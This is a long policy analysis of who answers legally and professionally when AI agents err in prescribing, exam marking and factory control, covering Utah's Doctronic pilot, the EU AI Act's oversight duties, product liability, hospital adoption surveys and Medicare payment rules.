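Official bodies have mostly allowed AI to help with marking while keeping a person responsible for the result. In 2024 Ofqual said that an exam board using AI as the sole marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules. This protects the most important grades but doesn't cover homework. For everyday work, England's Department for Education holds the member of staff and the school responsible for anything AI helps to produce. In the United States, the Department of Education recommended in 2023 that schools keep "humans in the loop" and rejected the idea of replacing teachers with AI.

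The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring human oversight, among other duties, for AI that it classes as high-risk. This includes systems that evaluate what students have learned and, as Constantin (2026) notes in *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*, software that monitors students during exams. A European university that buys monitoring software to keep students' agents out of its exams therefore takes on legal duties for that software, and has to appoint people who can overrule it when it flags a student.

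## Who answers for what an agent does

The people a European university appoints to overrule its exam software may also be the people it blames when the software is wrong. Whether that is fair depends on the sense in which they are accountable. At least four senses matter when an agent causes harm:

- Explanation means giving the reasons for an action and the evidence behind it, so that the injured person can challenge it.
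- Legal liability means that a court can order someone to pay for the harm.
- Professional discipline means that a licensing body can warn, restrict or strike off a practitioner, whether or not the mistake hurt anyone.
- Repair means putting the harm right as far as possible, by treating the patient, correcting the mark or guarding the machine.

No single party has to carry all four. An insurer can pay for a surgical injury even if the surgeon did nothing that deserves discipline. The payment doesn't correct the patient's records, and if nobody corrects them, the same mistake can happen again.

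### What a signature proves

Most workflows settle the matter with a signature, so that whoever approves the agent's proposal answers for it. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The signer knew what the agent proposed and on what evidence.
2. The signer could have refused or changed it.
3. Someone who knowingly lets through a harmful action that they could have stopped is responsible for the harm.

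A physician who reads ten renewals a day alongside the patients' full records satisfies the first two conditions, but a reviewer who has only three seconds for each approval doesn't satisfy the first.

People who hold the signer responsible argue that nobody forced the hurried physician to approve renewals unread, so the fault lies in the decision to sign. Licensing boards view a doctor who signs blank prescription forms in much the same way. The argument is convincing if the physician could have refused the workload without losing the job, unless even a careful reader would have missed the error.

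In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although the control systems had given them confusing information.

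In March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had chosen to leave one person alone with a dull task for hours, and to switch off the car's built-in emergency braking while its software drove.

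Elish's objection also has a limit, because the patient may have nobody to turn to if the physician can blame the software and the company can blame the physician. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, wrote to Utah's AI office that clinicians remain exposed to professional liability while AI companies try to avoid equal accountability. The group wants no AI to practise medicine independently without clear physician accountability. That requirement alone would add to the burden on clinicians, whom the group already considers unfairly exposed, so it makes sense only if the company is liable too.

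A better solution is to separate payment from blame. Employers already pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. A clinic or developer could pay for an agent's mistakes in the same way, while licensing boards disciplined only people who had both knowledge and control.

This would also give the party that can prevent harm a reason to do so. Suppose an extra check in the software costs $40,000 and would prevent two injuries worth $100,000 each. A company that has to pay for the injuries saves $160,000 by adding the check. If the reviewing physicians' insurers pay instead, the company loses $40,000 by adding it, and the physicians can't change the software.

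### One harmful renewal in Utah

The following case is invented. A woman in Utah takes apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list. When she asks for a renewal, she tells the agent that she now takes naproxen every day for back pain. Naproxen, a painkiller, makes serious bleeding more likely in people on blood thinners. The agent approves 90 days of apixaban anyway and sends the renewal to the pharmacy. A month later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

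A physician may or may not have read the renewal first, depending on the phase of the pilot and now on the drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has changed the agreement so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Suppose the anti-clotting drugs have advanced, so no physician saw this renewal before it went out.

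| Party | Can the patient sue? | Will the licensing division act? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Yes | No, as long as it kept to the agreement |
| Physician who only lent a name to the renewal | Yes | No |
| Physician who dealt with the patient directly | Yes | It can |
| Pharmacist | Yes | It can |
| State officials | Only as far as the law allows, and Doctronic bears the cost | Not applicable |

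It should be easy to explain why the agent renewed the drug, because Doctronic promised in its proposal to log every decision point and keep the log available for review. But the agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed also exempts the company's AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The woman may still be able to get her data through a lawsuit or under federal privacy law, which the agreement leaves in force. It would be better if she didn't need a lawyer to learn that the agent had received the word "naproxen" and renewed the drug anyway.

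The licensing division's promise not to act against Doctronic holds only while the company follows the agreement. In its May memorandum, the state proposed that a patient on a blood thinner who reports a new painkiller should go to a physician. If that rule was in force, the renewal arguably broke the terms, and the division could pursue the company as it would any unlicensed prescriber. If it was not yet in force, the same injury might lead to no action.

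The office states that each prescription goes out under the licence and National Provider Identifier (NPI) of an overseeing physician, who is the prescriber of record. The NPI is a number that identifies a health care provider in American prescribing and billing systems. In the acne pilot, the record also marks the prescription as AI-initiated beside the prescriber's NPI, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

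The division has agreed not to discipline Doctronic's physicians for relying on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber", provided that they don't interact directly with a patient or another provider. The office nevertheless tells the public that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". Both statements can be true, because the standards still exist and the division has only agreed not to enforce them in this situation. The distinction would make little difference to the woman, because the office advises people to take complaints about a practitioner's conduct to the licensing division, which has already agreed not to discipline the named physician in her case.

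Under the condition on contact, a named physician who telephones the woman about the naproxen loses the protection and has to answer under the ordinary rules. It is reasonable to hold a physician who takes part in her care to those rules, but the condition may discourage physicians who want to be sure of the protection from calling.

A physician's name on so many prescriptions is also weak evidence that the physician controls them. If the service issues 1,000 renewals a month under one physician's NPI and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, that physician is the prescriber of record for 12 harmful renewals a year. Even if the physician reviews a tenth of all renewals, they will read about one of those 12 on average.

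### The patient's claim for money

The agreement does not waive any of the woman's legal remedies. The law firm Holland & Knight says the three newer Utah agreements likewise give neither the company nor its clinicians a liability shield and leave the professional standard of care unchanged. The state's summary of its agreement with Legion Health makes the same point. So the named physician could be safe from action by the licensing division and still face a malpractice claim over the same renewal.

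To win that claim, she would generally have to show that the physician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent colleague and so caused the bleeding. The physician's lawyer would probably answer that a competent colleague in the same role would not have read the renewal either. That defence is awkward because it uses the programme's design to excuse everyone who works in it.

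Her claim against the company raises a different difficulty. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who warned about scope creep, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI is responsible in the same way. She said courts haven't settled the question, mostly because few people have brought such claims. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that Alan Smith, the chair of the state's medical board, speaking for himself, asked the same question that month.

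A court could judge the agent's work by the standard of a competent physician, or treat the software as a product and ask whether it was defective. Under the physician standard, the woman could easily compare the renewal with what a good doctor would have done about the naproxen. Under the product approach, she might need experts to show that a safer design was available, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

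Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician. The policy makes it more likely that money is available to pay a claim, but an insurer normally pays only when its customer is liable, so the policy can't settle whether Doctronic is liable. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, says such cover may influence how regulators and courts assign responsibility, but still advises providers to examine their own exposure.

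In her March 2026 commentary on the pilot, Mello objected that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm its products cause, according to Stanford Health Policy's summary, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Although the state had preserved patients' right to sue, the company asked them to give up much of it by clicking "agree". Mello also objected that the state had not planned an independent evaluation, but the state has since begun one.

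American courts don't always enforce such terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's highest court refused to let a hospital rely on a release that a patient had signed on admission. It is uncertain whether a Utah court would treat an online renewal service like a hospital. Even if a disclaimer is unenforceable, a patient who believes it may never call a lawyer.

Utah appears to have accepted the criticism. In slides for the medical board, the state lists changes to Doctronic's terms "to clarify liability" and names Mello as a member of its health care AI advisory group. The AI office now says companies in its programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must carry insurance for AI-related claims or insure themselves. Neither requirement is in the agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025, so the state presumably added them later. The word "broadly" leaves room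 for narrower disclaimers, such as one for patients who give incomplete answers, which could matter in a large share of disputes.

Under the agreement, Doctronic must hold the AI office, the licensing division and their staff harmless from any claims that arise from its work. The agreement does not require it to do the same for the physicians whose names appear on the renewals. The state has considerable control over the risk because it decides when physicians may stop reading every case, yet it bears almost none of the cost. Regulators rarely pay for the mistakes of the firms they supervise, and this may be unavoidable. The officials must still explain themselves to the legislature, and the AI office reports to it every year.

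Compensation for harm is the weakest part. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance* notes that Utah's statute lets such agreements include restitution to users, but Doctronic's does not. If the woman needs money for her hospital bill next week, she depends on the company's goodwill or a quick settlement. Doctronic must report her injury to the state once it learns of it. In the pilots where AI starts treatment, stricter rules require a company to report a severe injury within 24 hours and return every case to physician review. These requirements would protect later patients and should apply to renewals too.

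### Doctors, licences and the FDA

Doctors' organisations and the supporters of autonomous AI disagree about whether software should ever hold clinical authority of its own. At the start of the year, the American Medical Association (AMA) was firmly opposed to the idea. Its chief executive, John Whyte, warned in January that using AI to renew prescriptions without a physician's input poses serious risks. In June he called renewals the start of a "slippery slope" that could lead to AI ordering diagnostic tests.

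The AMA's October framework on agentic AI is more open to AI having clinical authority, because it implies that some systems may eventually earn it. But the framework doesn't settle who pays when such a system injures someone. Whyte's objection also still applies, because a good record on renewals would not show that the same system can order tests well.

Utah is considering a more radical approach. One of the long-term models in the state's slides would give an AI a licence like a physician's. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce standards. The other models are collaboration under a physician, structured clinical trials and oversight of a system throughout its life. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs, if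 the state authorises it and the FDA has approved or cleared it.

A licence has practical advantages. Utah had about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate when it prepared the slides, and negotiating a separate set of exceptions for each is slow. Under a licensing system, one published standard would apply to all of them, and patients could look up whether a system was in good standing.

An AI agent can't be disciplined the way a physician can. The threat of losing a licence affects how carefully doctors work because they have careers to protect. Software has no such motive, so only the company behind it can respond to the threat. An update can also change an agent overnight, while a doctor's abilities change slowly. A workable licence would therefore have to cover one version of the software and name a company with enough money to pay for the agent's mistakes. Such a licence would closely resemble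 the approval of a medical product, which is already the FDA's job.

The FDA has so far stayed out of the Utah pilots. In January it took no position on Doctronic and said the matter was outside its purview, according to a Politico report summarised by Becker's Hospital Review. By July the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or later require Doctronic to seek authorisation.

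The claim that the pilot is outside the FDA's remit is open to doubt. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. An agent that renews a prescription before any professional looks at it doesn't obviously qualify for that exemption. The health agents in the ARPA-H programme, which will also prescribe, must go to the FDA. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, said the FDA "is going to figure out what it's going to figure out." Utah can waive only its own rules, and Holland & Knight lists the federal prescription requirement and the FDA's authority over devices among the limits a state cannot change.

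Federal approval could also make it harder for patients to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest form of review. If a prescribing agent passed that review, its patients might lose much of their right to sue, although the agent would have been checked more thoroughly before they used it.

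### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

European law starts from the duty to supervise. The AI Act places its main duties on AI that it classes as high-risk, and divides them between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer that uses it. EU legislators postponed these duties in 2026, so the dates now are:

| EU law | Starts to apply | Relevant examples |
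|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Marking, admissions, exam monitoring |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Medical devices that need outside assessment |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | A new bottling line |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Devices, machines and software |

Article 14 mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit each system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the provider can build them in or specify what the deployer must do. The examples in the next table are invented.

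| What Article 14 requires overseers to be able to do | An agent that marks essays |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | Teachers know that it was never tested on poetry |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The school shows them how often they accept its marks unchanged |
| Interpret the output correctly | They know whether a score of 70 is a mark or a confidence rating |
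| Disregard, override or reverse the output | They can enter a different mark |
| Stop the system safely | They can halt the marking before results go out |

Article 26 requires the deployer, such as the school or hospital, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace. If a listed system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them it is in use.

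Neither article requires a human in the loop in the narrow sense. The Act requires at least two people to verify a result, but only for certain biometric identification systems. A school could therefore comply by having a teacher watch the marking and intervene when needed, although this teacher would read few of the essays. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias is also weaker than it seems, since the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse with flawed advice.

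The word "authority" in Article 26 is more useful. It would stop a school from relying on a group like Ofqual's advisory group for its oversight. It also makes a moral crumple zone harder to create, because a deployer that gives an overseer no time or power has broken its own duty. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Besides marking and exam monitoring, the education list covers AI that decides admissions or assigns a student to a level of education. It also covers AI whose evaluations steer what a pupil learns next, so some tutoring agents probably fall under it. A system that does only a narrow task can be exempt from the high-risk class. For example, if a teacher marks all the essays and an agent then flags marks that look out of line with the rest, the agent may qualify for this exemption, as long as it doesn't replace or influence the teacher's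 marks without proper human review.

The later date applies in medicine. AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. European device rules require that assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. An agent that prescribes would almost certainly be high-risk, but one that only books appointments generally would not.

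Another gap is that the high-risk duties mostly do not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date until someone significantly changes their design, although the Act sets a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities. A private school could buy a marking agent in November 2027 and use it for years without the duties that would apply if it had bought the same product later.

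### Machines and defective products

The Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines when they reach the market. A machine whose control system can change its own behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If self-learning software performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it.

For a factory that adds an agent to an old production line, the most important rule is the one on substantial modification. Someone who changes a machine, physically or digitally, in a way the manufacturer didn't plan may take on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part. This happens if the change creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk, and the machine then needs new protective measures. Adding an agent that can restart motors might count as a substantial modification, but adding one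 that only drafts work orders wouldn't.

The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software and AI, without proving that anyone was careless. They must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke mandatory safety rules. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

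Two further rules would have helped the woman in Utah. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability, and it can't reduce what it owes the victim because someone else also made a mistake. A developer that sold a defective agent would therefore owe full compensation even if a tired physician had approved the agent's output, although it might later recover part of the money from the clinic.

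The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims depend on national law.

### An injury and a wrong mark

Suppose the bottling line is in an EU country in 2028, and an engineer approved the agent's faulty restart code after it passed every simulation. The motor started as soon as the guard door closed and crushed the hand of a technician who was still reaching in from the other side.

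The technician can probably get money fastest from the national scheme for workplace injuries, which in many countries pays without proof of fault. The technician could then claim the rest from the agent's developer. The developer can't use the engineer's approval to reduce what it owes, but it can argue that the agent was not defective, for instance if it sold the agent with clear instructions to test each program on the actual line before loading it. No court has decided whether one dangerous program makes the agent that wrote it a defective product.

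If the new restart function counts as a substantial modification, the bottling company may have taken on the manufacturer's duties and could be liable to the technician on that basis too. The company can't claim for its spoiled bottles under the directive, because they are business property.

The engineer's share of the fault depends on what the approval screen showed. If it listed a second person at the machine among the situations the tests had left out, the engineer had both knowledge and control. If it showed only a row of passed tests, and the company expected 20 approvals a day, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the approval step. An investigator who asks only who clicked "approve" will name the engineer in both cases. The plant has to add a reset button before anyone restarts the line. It also has to check every other program the agent wrote.

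The second case, in the same year, is a school-leaving essay. An agent gives it a draft mark of 12 out of 20, but a careful examiner would have given it 15. A teacher accepts the draft mark without reading the essay, and the pupil misses a place to study medicine by one point.

Nobody is physically hurt, so the pupil can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive only if the episode causes a recognised psychological illness. The AI Act doesn't provide compensation either, but it requires the school to tell the pupil that it used the system. The pupil can then demand a clear account of the AI's role in the decision and the main reasons for it. A teacher who never read the essay can't give a good account, so the request may well lead the teacher to read it properly for the first time.

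Data protection law also lets a pupil contest a significant decision that a machine made alone, and claim compensation for damage from an unlawful one. The school will reply that a teacher approved the mark. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar defence in a dispute about credit scoring. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A draft mark that teachers nearly always accept looks comparable, but it is unsettled whether the ruling applies to schools.

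Money is a poor remedy in any case, because the pupil wants the university place, which may have gone to someone else by the time the school corrects the mark. A school that uses an agent for such exams should therefore finish its appeals before universities make their final decisions, and agree with them in advance to hold places for pupils whose marks are in dispute.

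## What organisations have adopted and what holds them back

Hospitals have so far given agents mostly low-risk work. An agent that sends a computer fault to the wrong repair team, for example, wastes a few minutes but doesn't cause a legal dispute over liability. In February 2026, executives at four American health systems told Becker's Hospital Review that they used agents daily for administrative work, but most used few or none in clinical care.

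### Hospitals

Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, gave the most detail. One of its agents sorts every report of a computer fault. The agent handled more than 150,000 reports in five months, and Intermountain estimates that it has saved 20,000 staff hours. If both figures cover the same period, that is about eight minutes a report, which is believable for reading a message and finding the right team.

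Another agent has answered about 35,000 questions from employees to the personnel department. Intermountain says this equals the work of about 40 full-time staff, which is harder to believe. Forty people work roughly 80,000 hours a year, which would allow more than two hours per question if the questions arrived over a year, and nearly an hour if they arrived over five months. Either the figure of 40 includes other work or it is too high.

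Intermountain also uses agents to reschedule appointments, adjust job advertisements and compare clinical notes with insurers' requirements. These tasks are all administrative, even when the agent reads medical records.

The executives were more cautious about patient care. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine in Chicago said agents in high-stakes clinical work were "still in the first inning", but that his hospitals could tolerate some errors in paperwork and billing codes. Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth, in Arizona, was using agents for follow-up after discharge and testing before surgery. It reported that patients accepted them surprisingly well and that staff could care for more people, but it had not extended the agents beyond the departments that first tried them. Utah's prescription agents are also at the pilot stage.

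These are large organisations with their own technology executives, so a small rural hospital may well have adopted much less.

### Factories and schools

Some factories have gone further than hospitals in using AI for their core work. Yokogawa's controllers, which are not language models, are in regular use at a chemical plant in Japan and an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

Schools differ again, because students can adopt an agent without the school's consent. Teachers use AI mostly to prepare lessons.

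| Sector | Administrative or supporting work | Core work |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Routine at some large systems: fault reports, staff questions, appointments | Pilots and limited use: prescriptions in Utah, follow-up after discharge at HonorHealth |
| Factories | Products on sale, such as Siemens's copilots | Regular use at individual plants: Yokogawa's controllers |
| Schools | Lesson preparation, often with chatbots | Trials of supervised tutoring; students' own use, extent unknown |

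These examples come from press interviews, company announcements and trials, so they cannot show the rate of adoption across a whole sector. A survey that asked only whether an organisation "uses AI agents" could also mislead, because Intermountain and HonorHealth would both answer yes, although one was describing routine office work and the other a clinical experiment.

### How builders limit working agents

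The best evidence on how organisations run agents covers many industries at once. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The percentages below come from the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so the number of answers varies by question.

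| Subject of the question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the agent takes before a person intervenes | 60 | At most 10 in 68% of systems, fewer than 5 in 47% |
| How the team evaluates the agent (several answers allowed) | 31 | People 74%, another AI model 52%, fixed rules 42% |
| Main users | 67 | The organisation's own employees 52%, outside customers 40%, other software 8% |
| Reasons for building it (several answers allowed) | 66 | Higher productivity 80%, lower risk 12% |

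The 74 per cent is about 23 systems out of 31. Pan and colleagues count experts who test an agent during development as well as those who check its output in use, so the figure doesn't mean that a person approves every action in those systems. The limit of ten steps is also ambiguous, because an agent that looks up four documents and returns an answer to the employee who asked would presumably count as stopping for a person, even if the employee never checks the answer.

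In 16 of the 20 cases covered in the interviews, designers had fixed the order of the agent's work. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurers' approval for treatment, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order. Another can read a company's live systems but can write only bug reports for engineers. A third has the same access rights as the person using it. One team lets its agent explore freely, but only in an isolated environment where automatic tests check its work before it reaches the real system.

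Some teams combine several of the checks described earlier. A second model scores each output, experts read those with low scores, and the team checks a sample of the rest. The sample gives people a chance to find errors in outputs that the second model scored highly.

Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and events for agent builders, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. Many of the teams used models that newer ones have since replaced, so some may now let their agents run longer.

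### What staff expect and what they report

Intermountain's executives counted the hours that agents save, but the staff who would supervise clinical agents also expect new work. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* describes interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The clinicians hoped agents would take over documentation, scheduling and referrals and leave them more time for patients. They also expected to spend time checking and correcting the agents' entries and dealing with cases the agents could not finish. The paper calls this extra work "second-order workload".

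One nurse feared that staff would never be "fully 'done'", because the agent would keep running after they had finished their work. A hospital that counts only the minutes saved on documentation would miss this strain. But the interviewees were volunteers and were mostly describing the future, so the study can't show how often these problems would occur.

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who already use less autonomous software. Six were physicians, five were bank employees and five had jobs in areas such as recruitment, supply chains and restaurants. The paper uses "agentic" to describe the role a system plays at work, and several of the systems are ordinary scheduling or decision-support programs.

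The physicians still made the final decision. One radiologist mainly wanted the software to warn him when a poor scan made its findings less reliable. The bank employees no longer decided who got a loan, but they had to explain the result. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. Another had two customers in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could not explain why.

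Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry": workers answer for outcomes that the software has largely determined. A hospital could create it by holding nurses responsible for appointments that an agent books and the nurses cannot change.

The third group used software whose recommendations had become the expected choice. A recruiting director said that colleagues who disagreed with the software had to explain themselves to the team, while those who followed it did not. A hospital that makes reviewers justify rejections but not approvals would give a tired physician the same reason to agree.

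A restaurant worker said that when someone visited to check that the crew was following the scheduling software, the crew complied for a while and then went back to its own arrangements. An organisation can therefore buy a system, train its staff and report the system as adopted while the staff largely ignore it.

### How the expected savings disappear

Checking and correcting an agent's work can use up the time the agent saves. Suppose a nurse takes six minutes to book a follow-up visit. An agent now makes the booking, and the nurse checks it in one minute. One booking in ten goes wrong and takes 12 minutes to fix, which adds an average of 1.2 minutes per booking. The nurse therefore spends 2.2 minutes per booking and saves 3.8.

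If three bookings in ten go wrong and the nurse spends three minutes on each check, the average time per booking rises to 6.6 minutes, and the nurse would do better to make the bookings by hand. Approving each of the agent's actions separately would take even longer.

Many organisations would have trouble noticing if an agent saved less time than they expected. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39 per cent of teams had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26 per cent said no meaningful comparison existed. A team that measures how fast the agent works but leaves out the work staff do afterwards will overestimate the saving.

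Staff take longer to check an agent's work when liability is unclear. A nurse who expects to be blamed for a missed appointment has good reason to spend three minutes checking a booking instead of one. Unclear liability also makes buying an agent harder to justify, because a hospital can't estimate what a clinical agent's mistakes might cost until courts settle what its supplier owes.

The developers in the survey seemed less worried about this. As their top priority, 38 per cent chose technical performance, including reliability, while 17 per cent chose compliance and 3 per cent chose governance. But the survey covered only working agents, so it left out any projects that a hospital's lawyers had stopped and probably understates legal obstacles.

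Five of the 20 interviewed teams said that connecting an agent to older systems, with their existing security and compliance requirements, had restricted what it could do or where they could use it. For example, a hospital's record system might let outside software read appointments but not change them. An agent could then find a free slot at once, but a clerk would still have to enter the booking, so most of the time saving would be lost.

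In factories, some of this separation is deliberate. Security agencies recommend one-way connections, which would stop an office agent from changing a pump's settings even when the change would be useful. Operators who want an agent to control equipment may also need a simulator to train it in, like the one Yokogawa built for the Saudi plant. Engineers can't simply reuse a simulator of one process for another.

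A working connection also needs maintenance. Teams write an agent's instructions and tests around the behaviour of one model, and a newer model can break them. One team kept older models running alongside the new ones for this reason. Hospitals would face a harder choice, because they would have to repeat the clinical tests if they changed models and would miss improvements if they didn't.

Staff trust is a less straightforward obstacle, because more trust is not always better. A German nurse predicted that without training and involvement, staff would either reject such a system or trust it blindly. Blind trust would still save time but let errors through, so a high rate of use would be weak evidence that the introduction had gone well. The physicians and nurses wanted to know why the system had acted, what they could do if they disagreed and which actions would always be left to a person.

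### Payment rules written for human work

An agent that saves physicians time can lose a clinic money if insurers pay for that time. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) explains that Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, sets rates for more than 10,000 physician services according to the relative time, effort and practice costs they require. Software that takes a patient's history at night uses none of the physician's time, so the practice has to pay for the software but can bill little for its work.

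Medicare's billing rules will soon give medical practices little financial reason to let AI agents replace staff time in remote monitoring. Practices can bill for following patients' readings, such as blood pressure, between visits. From 2029, Medicare will pay only if the practice's own employees provide the clinical staff time, under the practitioner's supervision, according to The National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Remote Monitoring Guardrails for 2027* (2026). An agent could read every measurement and contact the patients who need help, but the practice would still need employees' time to bill. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, was trying to restrict outsourced staffing, and it still lets practices buy monitoring software.

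Medicare also takes back some of the expected savings. In 2026 it cut the part of the rate that pays for a clinician's work by 2.5 per cent for most services not billed by time. Holland & Knight's *CMS Releases CY 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025) attributes the cut to expected productivity gains from better workflows and new technology. The cut applies whether or not a practice has become more productive, so it puts some pressure on practices to adopt time-saving tools and leaves those that can't afford them worse off.

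Some software does earn a separate payment. Medicare will add up to $137.53 per hospital inpatient case in fiscal year 2027 for an AI tool that flags urgent findings on CT scans, according to the American College of Radiology's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*. Clinicians still decide on treatment.

In July 2026, CMS proposed a broader payment arrangement for hospital outpatients, called "Software as a Medical Service". Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* (2026) describes the category as clinical software that analyses patient data and produces a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation. Auble (2026), in *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*, reports that CMS listed 36 billing codes for it. CMS would temporarily pay for most of them through payment groups meant for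 new technology, at close to 2026 rates, while it collected data for a permanent payment method.

CMS has trouble pricing software because its systems start from the materials and labour a service uses. Suppose a company spends $1 million developing a program that costs almost nothing to run, and Medicare pays $50 per use. After 20,000 uses the company has recovered its costs, and after 200,000 it has received $10 million. A much lower rate might be fair for a widely used program but would ruin the maker of a program for a rare disease. Paying per use also rewards unnecessary use. CMS raised concerns about abuse and asked whether it should pay less when several billing codes for software appear on one claim.

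CMS released the final outpatient rule on 4 November 2026, and most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* (2026). The software terms above come from the July proposal. CMS changed other parts of the rule before finalising it, including a planned cut in drug payments, so hospitals should check the final software terms before budgeting for them.

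Even as proposed, the category would do little to fund most agents. It covers analysis that supports a clinician's decision, such as an estimate of stroke risk. An agent that books scans, chases results and renews prescriptions mostly does other work. Hospitals can fund such an agent only from the costs it saves or from payments for the surrounding care. This may be another reason why Intermountain started with fault reports and personnel questions, where an agent can save money without a billing code.

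### Whether oversight slows adoption

Human review slows some uses of agents. As long as physicians read every Doctronic renewal, each one adds to their work. The executives Becker's Hospital Review interviewed saw oversight as a condition of adoption. Jane Moran of Mass General Brigham said that governance, security and monitoring "have to come first", because agents can affect patients' care.

The production survey gives this second view some support. Developers named reliability as their main difficulty, yet they had working systems. In interviews, they said they had restricted the agents and kept people as the final check.

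But we can't tell from a sample of deployed agents what would have happened without those restrictions. Pan and colleagues also found that research prototypes run for many more steps than deployed agents before a person intervenes. Perhaps nobody would accept the prototypes without tighter limits, or perhaps the limits hold back agents that would have worked well without supervision.

Comparing tasks within hospitals doesn't show whether review limits adoption either. Hospitals use agents widely to sort fault reports, with little review, but only narrowly to prescribe, with a lot of review. The harm an error can do explains both the amount of review and the extent of use, so this comparison doesn't show that review caused the difference in use. Prescribing would still carry the same risks if a hospital removed the review.

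*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes the limits to models being unreliable over long unsupervised tasks. If that is right, people should be able to supervise agents less as models improve. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last longer, partly because many tasks have no quick way to check whether the agent was right. Programmers can run their tests within minutes, but the team behind the insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or money is lost. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but the hospital would still take a long time to find that out. Repeating the survey with current models would help distinguish between the two explanations.

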